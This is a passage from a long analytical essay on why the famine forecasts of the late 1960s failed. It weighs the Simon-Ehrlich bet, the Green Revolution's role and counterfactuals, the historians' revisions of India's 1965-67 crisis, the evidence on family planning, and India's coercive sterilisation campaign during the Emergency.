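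The outcome of the Simon-Ehrlich bet depends heavily on the starting year. In results reported in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), the investor Paul Kedrosky found that Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of those starting in the 1990s. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as a short sale of Ehrlich's metals by Simon, who would profit if their prices fell. It concludes that with a carefully chosen mix of metals, Ehrlich should have won more often than not.

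Simon was lucky, then, but the re-runs do not show that Ehrlich's theory was right. Each of the 98 decades shares nine of its ten years with the next, so a single price boom can give Ehrlich several wins in a row. A century contains only about ten separate decades, and one might expect to win six bets out of ten by tossing a coin. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count by McClintick and Emmett in which Simon wins five of the century's ten decades by large margins and also wins a bet over the whole century.

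Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compared prices from 1900 to 2022 and found that, with the possible exception of chromium, the metals cost about the same at the end as at the beginning, according to Econlib's summary of her 2024 article. Over that time, annual production of copper grew 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold. If the world had been running short of these metals, such an increase should have made them much more expensive. This longer record is better evidence for Simon's side than the result of the bet, but it supports a weaker claim than the one he bet on, which was that prices would fall.

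Lam, an optimist, lost a similar bet. During his 2011 address he invited his audience to bet against him on food prices, and Becker accepted. Becker and Lam (2021) describe the result in *A Wager on Global Food Prices 2001–2020*. They put $200 on each of five food groups and compared average inflation-adjusted prices in 2011–2020 with those in 2001–2010. The average rose by 19 per cent, and Lam owed Becker $194. Food production had kept growing faster than population, as Lam predicted, and prices did fall for most of the decade, but they started from such a high peak that their average stayed above that of the previous decade.

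Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a rematch in 1995, with 15 new bets on trends such as cropland per person, firewood per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused because most of these did not measure human welfare. He said it was as if he had predicted better athletic performances at the next Olympics and been offered a bet on the condition of the track. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, reports a later study by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak of how the bets would have gone. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven by 2004 and Simon one, with three unclear. But Simon would have won on all the measures he said he preferred, such as life expectancy, calories per person and fish consumption, except the rate of skin cancer.

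Both sets of trends were real. Cropland per person shrank while people ate more. Each man had picked measures that supported his own theory. None of Ehrlich's 15 proposals was a bet on mass famine.

### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich never withdrew his central argument. In 2009 he wrote that perhaps the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* was that it had been "much too optimistic about the future". Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, notes that Ehrlich expressed no regret about the book's influence on sterilisation in India or the one-child policy in China. Calling the book too optimistic amounts to a new forecast about a later date. That forecast may yet prove right, but it would not make the predictions whose deadlines have passed correct.

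His defenders have a stronger case about hunger. In the World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026), Steve Hansch writes that more than 300 million young children have died of malnutrition in poorer countries since the book appeared. Totals like this usually include children who died of infections, such as measles or diarrhoea, that they would have survived if well fed. These deaths are just as terrible as deaths in a famine, and critics who treat the years since 1968 as a simple success story tend to overlook them.

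But Hansch's total of 300 million deaths over 58 years does not vindicate Ehrlich's forecast. It averages about five million deaths a year, in a population that more than doubled, while Ehrlich had forecast a sudden rise to something like 20 million a year. If starvation had simply continued at his minimum estimate for 1968, about 200 million people would have died by 2026. The defence replaces Ehrlich's claim that mass famine was about to begin with a claim that chronic hunger would continue.

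Hansch also argues that large famines became rarer partly because Ehrlich's warnings helped persuade the American government to set up its Famine Early Warning System in the 1980s. If so, Ehrlich deserves credit for it, but the success of such programmes also counts against his prediction that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs". People who warned that famine was likely without a great effort, as President Johnson's advisers did, can much more easily argue that their warnings helped prevent it.

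### World3 and later data

Defenders of the alarm often turn from Ehrlich to *The Limits to Growth*. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared several decades of data on population, food, industry, pollution and resources with different runs of World3, the book's computer model. The closest match was the standard run, which ends in collapse. Herrington's later comparison was more mixed, and two other runs fitted best. In one, resources are more plentiful and pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, technology improves very fast, and output declines later without a collapse. In both, food and industrial output stop growing around the present.

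These comparisons show that the model described half a century of growth reasonably well. They are weak evidence about whether or when collapse will come, because the runs look alike while everything is still growing, and Herrington found that the differences between them were often still small. Food production was still outpacing population in every region when Becker and Lam settled their bet. The flat price of metals also counts against the standard run, in which industry declines because resources become too costly to extract. The next few decades will be a much better test of the model, but not of the famine forecast, which was never part of World3.

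### Environmental damage

Ehrlich's warnings about nature have held up better. Hansch cites the *Living Planet Report* of 2024, which found that monitored wildlife populations had shrunk by an average of 73 per cent since 1970. (This is the average percentage change per population, not the share of all wild animals lost.) People have cleared about 420 million hectares of forest for farms and other uses since 1990, and carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than 115 per cent since 1968. Some of this damage came from producing the harvests that prevented famine, and figures for food per head do not include it.

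How much of it to blame on population is still in dispute. Dorling argues that Ehrlich and Holdren's identity for environmental impact has nothing to do with population numbers, because population multiplied by consumption per person is just total consumption. The algebra is correct, but total consumption still depends on population, since half as many people each consuming the same amount would consume half as much in total. A better objection is that people differ enormously in how much they consume, and that most of the population growth since 1968 was in countries where the average person consumed little.

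Ehrlich warned of environmental deterioration in 1968, so his defenders did not invent this claim after the famines failed to arrive. The warning supports concern about population, since more people make most kinds of damage harder to limit. But accepting all of it in 1968 would have given a reader no reason to expect hundreds of millions of deaths over the next decade.

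## Did the Green Revolution save a sound forecast from coming true?

A common defence of the famine forecasters, that they reasoned well from what they knew and new varieties of wheat and rice then rescued the world, does not fit the evidence. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, gave the defence some support in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), where he recalled that widespread famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable only five years ago". But the defence works only if people would have died on roughly the predicted scale without the new seeds, and if a careful forecaster in 1968 could not have foreseen those seeds, and the evidence is against both conditions.

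### Why short wheat yields more

Wheat needs nitrogen, and the worn-out soils of Mexico and India contained little of it. Fertiliser supplies nitrogen, but a farmer who gave traditional wheat a large dose soon ran into a mechanical problem, because the stems grew taller and the ears heavier. When wind or rain tips a stem by an angle θ, the ear pulls on the base with a turning force of about

M = W · h · sin θ

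where W is the weight of the ear and h is its height above the ground. Fertiliser increases both W and h. Eventually the stem gives way and the plant falls flat, which farmers call lodging, and much of the grain is lost. In Mexico, lodging began to hold yields back at about 4.5 tons per hectare.

Borlaug's team found a remedy in Norin 10, a very short Japanese wheat, and began crossing it with their best Mexican plants in 1954. Its dwarfing genes make the plant respond weakly to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. The stem therefore stays short enough to hold up a heavy ear, and more of the plant's growth goes into grain. Under ideal conditions, the new wheat could yield nine tons per hectare.

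It also grew well far from Mexico. Many wheats flower according to day length, so a variety from one latitude often fails at another. To save time, Borlaug had been growing two generations a year, one near sea level in northern Mexico as the days got shorter, and one at 2,500 metres, ten degrees further south, as they got longer. Only plants that tolerated both did well, and their descendants could grow in India and Pakistan. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines applied the same idea of a short, sturdy plant to rice, and released its first great success, IR8, in 1966.

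The seeds were of little use on their own. Borlaug called them the catalyst and fertiliser the fuel. A kilo of nitrogen gave about 10 extra kilos of grain with the old wheat and 20 to 25 with the new. If a kilo of nitrogen costs as much as five kilos of wheat, a farmer gains five kilos by applying it to the old variety and 15 to 20 by applying it to the new one. He gains even more if the government guarantees a higher price for wheat, because the fertiliser then costs him fewer kilos of grain.

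He also needs water, because fertiliser does little in dry soil and he can lose everything he spent on it if the monsoon fails. Tube wells, which pump groundwater through a narrow pipe, let him irrigate when the crop needs it. Indian farmers sank about 70,000 of them in the 1969–70 season.

### Harvests before and after

Mexico's average wheat yield rose from 750 kilos per hectare in the early 1940s to nearly 3,000 in 1970. India and Pakistan adopted dwarf wheat much faster than Mexico had. In Borlaug's figures, 1965 was a record year in both countries, so later gains measured from that year are not just a recovery from drought.

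| Wheat harvest, million tons | 1965 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12.3 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 20.0 |
| Pakistan | 4.6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

Most farmers had expected about a ton of wheat per hectare in winter and a ton and a half of rice in summer. With new seeds, heavy fertiliser and good timing, the same land could produce five tons of wheat and seven of rice. Late sowing cut these yields to three and four tons. Few farmers did that well, and India's wheat land averaged only about 1.4 tons per hectare in 1970, when nearly two-thirds of it was planted with older varieties. But a farmer who switched and followed the recommended methods could expect his net income per hectare to rise from $37 to $162, which helps explain why the seeds spread so quickly.

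Borlaug thought the phrase "green revolution" might be premature. Only wheat, rice and maize had improved much, mostly on irrigated land, and the yields of beans and lentils had hardly changed.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1968

The table sets the development of the new seeds beside the spread of the alarm.

| Year | Seeds and harvests | The alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Research begins in Mexico | |
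| 1948 | Mexican wheat yields start to climb | Vogt and Osborn publish their bestsellers |
| 1954 | Crosses with Norin 10 begin | Hugh Moore publishes his pamphlet |
| 1956 | Mexico becomes self-sufficient in wheat | |
| 1963 | India and Pakistan begin trials of dwarf wheat | |
| 1966 | IR8 rice; India imports 18,000 tons of wheat seed | |
| 1967 | Pakistan imports 42,000 tons of wheat seed | The Paddocks publish *Famine 1975!* |
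| 1968 | Record wheat harvests; an American aid official, William Gaud, coins "green revolution" | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* in May |

Before the famine forecasts appeared, Mexico had gone from importing more than half its wheat to growing all of it, and trials in India and Pakistan had been going well for several years. The seed imports were small, but farmers could multiply the seed quickly. At about 100 kilos per hectare, 18,000 tons sows 180,000 hectares, little more than 1 per cent of India's wheat land. If those fields yield three tons per hectare and farmers keep the whole crop for seed, they can sow 5.4 million hectares the next year. By 1969–70 Indian farmers were growing the new wheat on about 4.9 million hectares.

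Nobody could have been sure that this would work. A plant disease might have destroyed the crop, or the government might have failed to supply fertiliser. But Borlaug's team expected West Pakistan to become self-sufficient in wheat in 1970, five years before the Paddocks' deadline, and it did so two years early, in 1968.

The Paddocks knew about the new wheat varieties and thought they would do too little. Ehrlich thought it was too early to evaluate them, which was reasonable, but that uncertainty also made it too early to say that nothing could prevent the famines. It was no longer too early by February 1970, when *The Population Bomb* went into its twelfth printing, still predicting famine in that decade. India's latest wheat harvest had beaten the previous record by half.

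### Borlaug's warning

Borlaug did not think he had refuted Malthus. In his Nobel lecture, he called the Green Revolution "a temporary success" that had given humanity "a breathing space". He said it could provide enough food for another three decades if governments fully implemented it, but the gains would not last unless people also curbed population growth, which he called the "Population Monster". He calculated that 2 per cent annual growth would bring the world's population to 6.5 billion by 2000.

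When his three decades ended, there were about six billion people, and they had more food per head than their parents had. This does not refute him, because his warning was conditional and population growth did slow. He was optimistic that people would see the danger within twenty years and have fewer children. He therefore shared the concern about population but rejected the famine forecast's central claim, that no effort could prevent famine.

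He also saw that larger harvests alone would not end hunger. He said an extra 30 per cent of cereals would be enough in theory, but the poorest people had little or no money to buy them. Sen later found the same problem in Bangladesh.

### The world without the new seeds

In *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (2001), the economists Evenson and Gollin estimated what would have happened without the seeds, using studies of eleven food crops in developing countries. For each crop, they multiplied the share of land under modern varieties by the gain from switching to them. They then removed these gains from a computer model of world farming, which finds the prices at which supply and demand balance, and compared the result with actual conditions in 1999. For their low estimate, they removed only the gains from plant breeding since 1965. For their high estimate, they also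 removed a quarter of all other gains in farm productivity, because they assumed that some of these depended on the seeds. They summarised the project for *Science* in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003).

Evenson, Rosegrant and colleagues (2006), in *Green Revolution Counterfactuals*, added detail on particular crops. Together the two papers give this picture of a world without the new varieties:

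| Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Food crop prices | 35 to 66 per cent higher |
| Wheat prices | 29 to 61 per cent higher |
| Rice prices | 80 to 124 per cent higher |
| Food crop production | 8 to 12 per cent lower |
| Land under food crops | 3 to 5 per cent more |
| Malnourished children in developing countries | 6 to 8 percentage points more, or 32 to 42 million |
| Malnourished children in South Asia | 12 to 15 percentage points more |

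In the model, production falls by much less than one might expect because higher food prices lead farmers everywhere to plough more land and rich countries to grow more wheat and maize for export.

In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) used differences in when improved varieties of each crop appeared, rather than relying on a model of this kind. Across 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of crops that had received new varieties with those of crops that had not. They also used the mix of crops that each country grew before the Green Revolution to predict how much it stood to gain. Countries that grew mostly wheat and rice gained earlier and more than those that grew mostly cassava and sorghum.

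Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income in these countries would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010. If it had never come, income might have been half as high, though they stress that this figure is very uncertain. The weak point is that countries dependent on rice and wheat may have grown richer for other reasons. They checked that crop yields were not diverging before the new seeds arrived, but that does not rule out a separate cause of Asia's economic growth.

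Delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010, because the Green Revolution lowered birth rates. This is the most awkward result for a follower of Malthus. Evenson and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their data, 100 fewer calories per person per day go with about 0.45 more deaths a year per 1,000 people but about 0.54 more births, so hunger kills people in these estimates without bringing the population down.

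IATP, an American group that campaigns on farm policy, denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of the fall in hunger, and complains that Evenson and Gollin merely found an alternative hard to imagine. Mantell (2003) does quote their remark that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" would have met the needs of so many people with less environmental damage, but their estimates come from the model, not from that remark. A better objection is that governments facing much higher food prices would probably have built more irrigation and paid farmers more. The model leaves out most of that response, so it may exaggerate the loss.

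### Could the missing food have cost hundreds of millions of lives?

The equations of Evenson and colleagues make a rough answer possible. They link child malnutrition to calories, and the estimated rise in malnutrition corresponds to a loss of about 350 to 450 calories per person per day by 1999, or 14 to 18 per cent of the average diet. The number of extra deaths each year is then

D = 0.0045 · C · N

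where C is the daily loss of calories per person and N is the population in thousands.

The loss would have been much smaller in the 1970s, when the new varieties were still spreading. If it grew steadily from zero in 1965, it would have averaged 100 to 125 calories over that decade. With about three billion people in the developing countries, that means 13 to 17 million extra deaths in ten years, whereas Ehrlich's forecast implied at least 200 million.

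The formula gives 20 million deaths a year only if people lose about 1,500 calories a day. The average diet in these countries contained about 2,200 calories in 1970, so people would have been left with about 700. The forecast therefore required food supplies to collapse, whereas without the new seeds they would only have grown more slowly.

The same calculation gives eight to ten million extra deaths a year by 1999, and more than 100 million over the last three decades of the century. Young children would have suffered most. In 2000 about 101 of every 1,000 children in the countries studied died before the age of five, and the equations put the figure at roughly 140 to 155 without the new varieties. Most of these deaths would have come from infections, not from the kind of famine Ehrlich described, but the estimates are the best reason to think that the Green Revolution saved an enormous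 number of lives.

All these totals are rough. Evenson and colleagues allowed for differences in schooling, doctors and rural crowding, but poorly fed countries also tend to have dirtier water and worse government, which may have caused some of the harm attributed to hunger. On the other hand, the formula assumes that every lost calorie does the same harm, whereas deaths climb steeply once people are close to starving. A shortage that fell mainly on the landless poor in one bad year could have killed many more than the average suggests.

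If the Green Revolution prevented a predicted famine, it most likely did so in India. India's 1970 wheat harvest was 7.7 million tons larger than its 1965 record, a gain of about 130 calories a day per person. The United States had shipped more than that to India in 1966, nine million tons of wheat, so food aid could have filled the gap. That would have been much harder after 1972, when the world's grain surplus disappeared. Without the new wheat, a serious famine in India in 1973 or 1974 is therefore plausible, but one that killed hundreds of millions of people is not.

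### How grave was India's crisis of 1965–67?

In the usual story, India was close to starvation when the Green Revolution's seeds arrived. According to ThePrint's *Hungry India, a nawabi US President, 'Mexican blood'*, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked Indians to skip a meal on Mondays in 1965, during a war with Pakistan. Two years of drought followed, and American newspapers reported famine in the state of Bihar.

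Several historians have challenged this story, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone brought their work together in *New Histories of the Indian Green Revolution* (2019). He draws heavily on Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World* (2010). In Cullather's account, India imported wheat because of its policies, not because it had too many people. The government favoured heavy industry over farming, and cheap wheat that the United States wanted to get rid of gave Indian farmers little reason to grow more. Millions of acres also went from rice to jute, much of it for export to America.

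Cullather also doubts that there was a famine. President Johnson talked up the danger because he needed Congress to pay for more food aid, which he tied to faster family planning in India. India's agriculture minister called this scaremongering. Reporters looked for starving peasants but couldn't find any, and demographers later found little evidence of extra deaths, even in Bihar. The poor there did have a hard year, but mainly because commercial crops such as jute and sugarcane failed, which left them without farm work.

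In a blog post reprinted in GMWatch's *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), Stone puts the number of lives the Green Revolution saved in India at "zero". He asks who would have starved once the rains returned, if hardly anyone had starved during a rare two-year drought.

That does not follow. Few people died in 1966–67 partly because India imported so much American wheat and the government in Delhi invoked its famine codes, the rules for emergency relief, so the danger may still have been serious. Stone's question also leaves out the droughts of the 1970s, when India had many more people to feed and the world had less spare grain, as well as the slower deaths of undernourished children. His evidence is much stronger against Ehrlich's claim that India was beyond saving, because a poor country used imports and relief to get through two failed monsoons with few famine deaths.

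### Were the seeds decisive?

Historians also question how much the Green Revolution increased India's harvests. Stone cites a 2015 dissertation by Kapil Subramanian that compares growth before the drought with growth during the Green Revolution. Wheat output grew faster in the later period, but growth in the rice harvest slowed from 3.5 per cent a year to 1.9, and growth in total food grains slowed from 2.8 per cent to 1.9. On Stone's own graph, grain output follows a nearly straight line through the second half of the century, with no jump after 1967. He also points out that cotton, tea and jute had record yields when the rains returned, so the bumper wheat crop of 1968 is weak evidence that the new seeds raised yields.

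This is a useful correction to comparisons of 1968 with a drought year, but wheat kept rising, and by 1970 the harvest was 63 per cent above the old record. The straight line is also less damaging than it looks, because some fall in the percentage growth rate is just arithmetic. Adding two million tons a year is 4 per cent growth for a harvest of 50 million tons but 2 per cent for one of 100 million.

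More importantly, the old trend in output might not have continued without the new seeds, because the earlier sources of growth may have been weakening. A researcher who studied Indian farms just before the Green Revolution recalls, in a piece for the Institute of Development Studies in Sussex, that spare land was running out. Across India, growth in both the cropped area and the irrigated share slowed sharply from the early 1960s.

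Stone and the historians he cites reply that wheat production grew partly by displacing other food crops. In The Conversation's *The Green Revolution is a warning, not a blueprint*, he attributes the boom mainly to a government decision to pay more for wheat, which led farmers to plant less of other crops. Wheat probably did displace pulses, whose yields also fell. The argument is less convincing for rice, since farmers could grow rice in summer and wheat in winter on the same field.

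Subramanian suggests that the main cause was the tube well. In 1965 the World Bank persuaded India to support private wells, and by 1969 there were almost a quarter of a million. A farmer's adoption of the new seeds depended on having a well. The north-west also had a head start. The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened* notes that Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals, improved seeds and many farmers who owned their land.

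Baranski, another of the historians, examined Borlaug's claim that his wheat would do well almost anywhere. According to Stone, she found that it beat the tall Indian varieties only when farmers applied at least 80 kilos of fertiliser per hectare. At that rate, all the nitrogen India used in 1964–65 would have covered fewer than seven million hectares, about half its wheat land, with nothing left for rice or cotton. This evidence suggests that Borlaug's team oversold the wheat when they said it did not necessarily need heavy fertiliser or irrigation.

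The seeds still mattered. When a result requires several things together, each can look like the main cause. A farmer without a well had no reason to risk money on fertiliser, but even with a well he needed short wheat, because taller wheat fell over when heavily fertilised. The IDS researcher remembers that large doses did not pay with traditional seeds and little controlled irrigation. The historians have shown that wells and prices deserve far more credit than they usually get. This also weakens the excuse that the rescue was an unforeseeable scientific miracle, since governments already knew how to pay for wells and raise the price of grain.

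### Did fear of population growth pay for the research?

A forecast can fail because people act on it. If fear of overpopulation led people to fund the new seeds, the alarm might deserve credit for preventing famines.

Fear of population growth was one of the motives for the Green Revolution, though no one has measured how large a part it played. The Mexican programme began in 1943, when Mexico's government asked the Rockefeller Foundation for help in growing more maize, wheat and beans. Its model, according to Stone, was earlier Rockefeller work with poor cotton farmers in the American South. But Cullather argues that it soon became a laboratory for Asia, where the foundation's experts believed that population was growing faster than the food supply. The Ford Foundation, which paid for much of the period's population research, joined Rockefeller in financing the rice institute in 1960. Gollin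 and colleagues describe the motives as a mixture of humanitarian concern and Cold War strategy, and say that attention went to countries that seemed at risk of famine and revolution.

Evenson and Gollin estimate that national programmes would have achieved 50 to 60 per cent of the Green Revolution without the international research centres. So even if donors had paid for all the centres because they were worried about population, and nobody else would have replaced the money, that worry would account for no more than about half of the gains.

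All of this came from the older, weaker concern about population. The famine forecasts came too late to have any part in it. India and Pakistan had ordered their seed before Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968, and the rice institute had been at work for seven years when the Paddocks published their book. The forecasts may have helped to raise money afterwards. In 1971 donors formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research to support the centres, and plant breeding added most to harvests in the 1980s and 1990s. But a new variety takes ten years or more to develop, so breeding work begun in response to Ehrlich's book would have given farmers nothing until the decade of predicted famines was almost over.

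## What did population policies achieve, and what did they cost?

People who worried about population put some money into crop research, but they mainly wanted fewer births, and fertility did fall. The world's total fertility rate dropped from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.3 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts the rate at 3.3 in 1990, so about two-thirds of the fall came before then. By 1976, 40 countries with 58 per cent of the world's people had official policies to reduce fertility. But families were also getting richer, moving to cities and losing fewer children to disease, so it is hard to say how much the policies contributed.

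### Where births fell first

These figures, in children per woman, come from Lam (2021), in *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health*:

| Country | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Colombia | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| China | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
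| Thailand | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| India | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Bangladesh | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The timing of fertility declines suggests that family planning programmes were not the main cause. India started the world's first national programme in the early 1950s, but its fertility hardly changed in the 1960s. Brazil's fell by more than one birth per woman in the same decade, although private organisations ran nearly all the family planning there. Fertility was already falling in both Brazil and Colombia by 1965, and large-scale funding for family planning only became available in the middle of that decade.

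The speed of the later declines is the best argument that family planning made a difference. Potts (2014), in *Getting family planning and population back on track*, points out that American fertility took 58 years to fall from 6 to 3.5 in the nineteenth century, when contraception and abortion were illegal. Thailand, with modern family planning, had a similar fall in eight years. But Thailand's health and income also improved faster. Its infant death rate fell by 60 per cent in 25 years, a fall that took Britain 120, and its income per head tripled in 30 years, which took Britain almost 90.

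### Did women want fewer children?

The comparison of Thailand with Britain comes from the economist Lant Pritchett, who thought that fertility fell because parents wanted smaller families and that contraceptive programmes played only a minor part. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), he used surveys in which women in developing countries said how many children they wanted. He recalculated each country's fertility rate without the births beyond that number and compared the result with the actual rate. Desired fertility accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in actual fertility between countries, and each extra wanted child went with roughly one extra birth.

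Mothers may claim to have wanted the children they already have, so Pritchett also used answers about the future, such as the share of women with four children who wanted no more, and got almost the same result. In 17 countries with two surveys some years apart, actual fertility had fallen by 1.08 births on average and desired fertility by 1.32. He concluded that family planning explained at most 5 per cent of the differences between countries. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with him that social and economic change was important but disagreed that programmes had only a small effect.

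His evidence is strong against the idea that poor women had large families mainly because they couldn't get contraceptives. It is weaker evidence about whether the programmes worked. A couple who want two children instead of six need some way to stop at two, and without contraception unwanted births would have risen much more as couples came to want fewer children. Programmes also tried to change what people wanted, partly in answer to criticism like Kingsley Davis's. South Korea ran the slogan "Stop at two, regardless of sex", and Indonesia published a pamphlet on what its religions taught about family planning. If such campaigns worked, they caused some of the fall in desired fertility.

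### The Matlab experiment

The best evidence on what a contraceptive programme can do by itself comes from Matlab, a poor and often flooded district of Bangladesh. According to *Bugs in the Bed*, the country had just been through a catastrophic storm, a war and a famine, and some commentators thought family planning could not succeed there. An earlier attempt in Matlab had failed. Elderly village midwives handed out pills and condoms but were not trained to deal with side effects. Use rose from 1 to 18 per cent of couples within three months, but was back to 1 per cent after a year.

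*Family Planning as an Investment in Development* (Joshi and Schultz, 2007) describes another attempt, which researchers began in October 1977 in 70 of the district's 149 villages. Educated local women who used contraception themselves visited every married woman of childbearing age about every two weeks, offering a choice of methods and advice on them. The other villages had only the ordinary government services.

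The researchers had not picked the villages at random. The programme villages lay next to one another, and by one register their fertility was already 8 per cent lower before the visits began. Joshi and Schultz therefore compared changes instead of levels:

effect = (programme villages after − before) − (other villages after − before)

They measured the number of children under five per woman aged 15 to 49, which averaged 0.81 in 1974. By 1982 it had fallen by 0.14 more in the programme villages than in the others, and in 1996 the difference was still 0.13. They estimated the reduction in fertility at about 15 per cent. Comparing changes in this way removes any constant difference between the two areas, but not a difference in their existing trends.

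Pritchett cites a bigger gap, 5.1 births per woman against 6.7 in 1980. But the total fertility rate drops when women postpone births, even if they have them later. A follow-up study that Lam discusses found that women in the programme area had 0.5 to 0.7 fewer children over their lifetimes. Their own health was no better 35 years later, which surprised the researchers. Their children got more schooling and scored clearly higher on cognitive tests, although the programme had by then added vaccines and other care for children.

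Pritchett accepted the Matlab result but thought no country could afford to copy it. The basic service cost about eight dollars a year per woman, which was 5 per cent of the average Bangladeshi's income and some 35 times what Asian governments typically spent. The service also accounted for only a small part of the fall in the district's fertility, from more than six children per woman in 1976 to 3.2 in 1995. However, the comparison villages had a government programme too, so the experiment measured what intensive visiting added to ordinary family planning, and the effect of having no programme at all remains unknown.

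### Spending and fertility across countries

The broadest case for the programmes comes from two economists at the London School of Economics, de Silva and Tenreyro, in *Population-Control Policies and Fertility Convergence*. Richer countries have lower fertility, but de Silva and Tenreyro found that fertility had also fallen among countries at the same level of income. Based on the 1960 relationship between income and fertility, a country with the average income of 2013 would have had about four children per woman. The actual figure was 2.5, a difference of about 1.5 births that rising incomes do not explain.

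They then looked at 37 countries with figures for family planning funds. Allowing for changes in income, schooling, urbanisation and infant deaths, they estimated that

extra change in fertility = −0.43 × ln(funds per head)

so a country that spent twice as much as another saw its fertility fall by a further 0.43 × 0.693 ≈ 0.3 births. (Their text links 1 per cent more money to 5 per cent lower fertility, which overstates their own result a hundredfold.) Fertility also fell further where independent raters judged the programme stronger.

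De Silva and Tenreyro say that they cannot establish cause and effect. A government that could run a good family planning service was probably also good at other things that reduce family size, and the few control variables account for only some of these. Using a model in a later paper, *The Fall in Global Fertility* (2020), they found that campaigns to change family-size norms sped up a fertility decline that would otherwise have been much more gradual.

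### How much can the alarm claim?

World fertility has fallen by three births per woman since 1963. Pritchett's results suggest that programmes account for a few tenths of a birth. The one and a half births left unexplained in the cross-country figures are a generous upper limit on the programmes' effect, since schooling, child survival and television must account for some of them. A reasonable guess is that the effect was between a few tenths of a birth and one birth, which would still mean hundreds of millions fewer people today.

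The alarm was not responsible for all of that. Margaret Sanger opened her first American birth control clinic in 1916, long before the Population Council existed, and many women would have wanted the pill whatever anyone thought about famine. The famine forecast was responsible for the least, because India's family planning programme was some 15 years old and the United States was already providing aid money when Ehrlich and the Paddocks published their books.

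Falling births also do not explain why the famines forecast for the 1970s did not happen. If a programme stops a tenth of all births for ten years in a country with 36 births a year per thousand people, it prevents 3.6 births per thousand each year. After a decade the population is about 3.5 per cent smaller than it would have been, and the missing people are all children under ten, who eat less than adults. Birth control could ease the pressure on food in the 1990s, but it worked far too slowly to prevent famines in the 1970s.

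### India's Emergency

India's programme began with clinics that couples could visit, but few came. In the mid-1960s the central government started giving each state a target for sterilisations and intra-uterine devices, and paid both the people who accepted and those who recruited them. In Kerala, a man could receive cash and food worth about a month's income for a vasectomy. Sterilisations rose in years of bad harvests and fell when the government ran short of money for the payments, which suggests that many men agreed because they were poor.

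In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilisation one of his causes. In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced that India could not wait for education and development to lower the birth rate. He said any state could make sterilisation compulsory if it thought the time was right.

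Most of the pressure came through the existing targets. *Sterilizations and immunization in India* (Pelras and Renk, 2021) describes how states set weekly sterilisation quotas for teachers, tax collectors, police and other public servants, who could lose their pay or their jobs if they missed them. Many had to get sterilised themselves. An account of the campaign quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* adds that people needed a sterilisation certificate to renew a driving or rickshaw licence, and that police picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops. According to The Luminary, a Lancaster University magazine, doctors sterilised 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

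A commission under Justice J. C. Shah later collected the totals, and *Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, reprints them. The table shows some of these totals.

| State or territory | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 |
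| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

Other sources give a slightly higher total; *Male sterilization and violence* puts it at 8.3 million operations, including 6.2 million vasectomies. The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

Nobody knows how many of the eight million sterilisations in 1976–77 were forced. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 for separate figures for forced and voluntary operations, the ministry supplied only the totals. Astral Codex Ten describes the voluntary share as "plausibly well below half". As a rough check, India recorded 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76, so if about that many people would have accepted anyway, two-thirds of the operations in 1976–77 resulted from the campaign. But the Emergency had already begun in 1975,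 so the earlier figure may also include forced operations, and a hungry man who agreed to be sterilised for money in an ordinary year was hardly choosing freely either.

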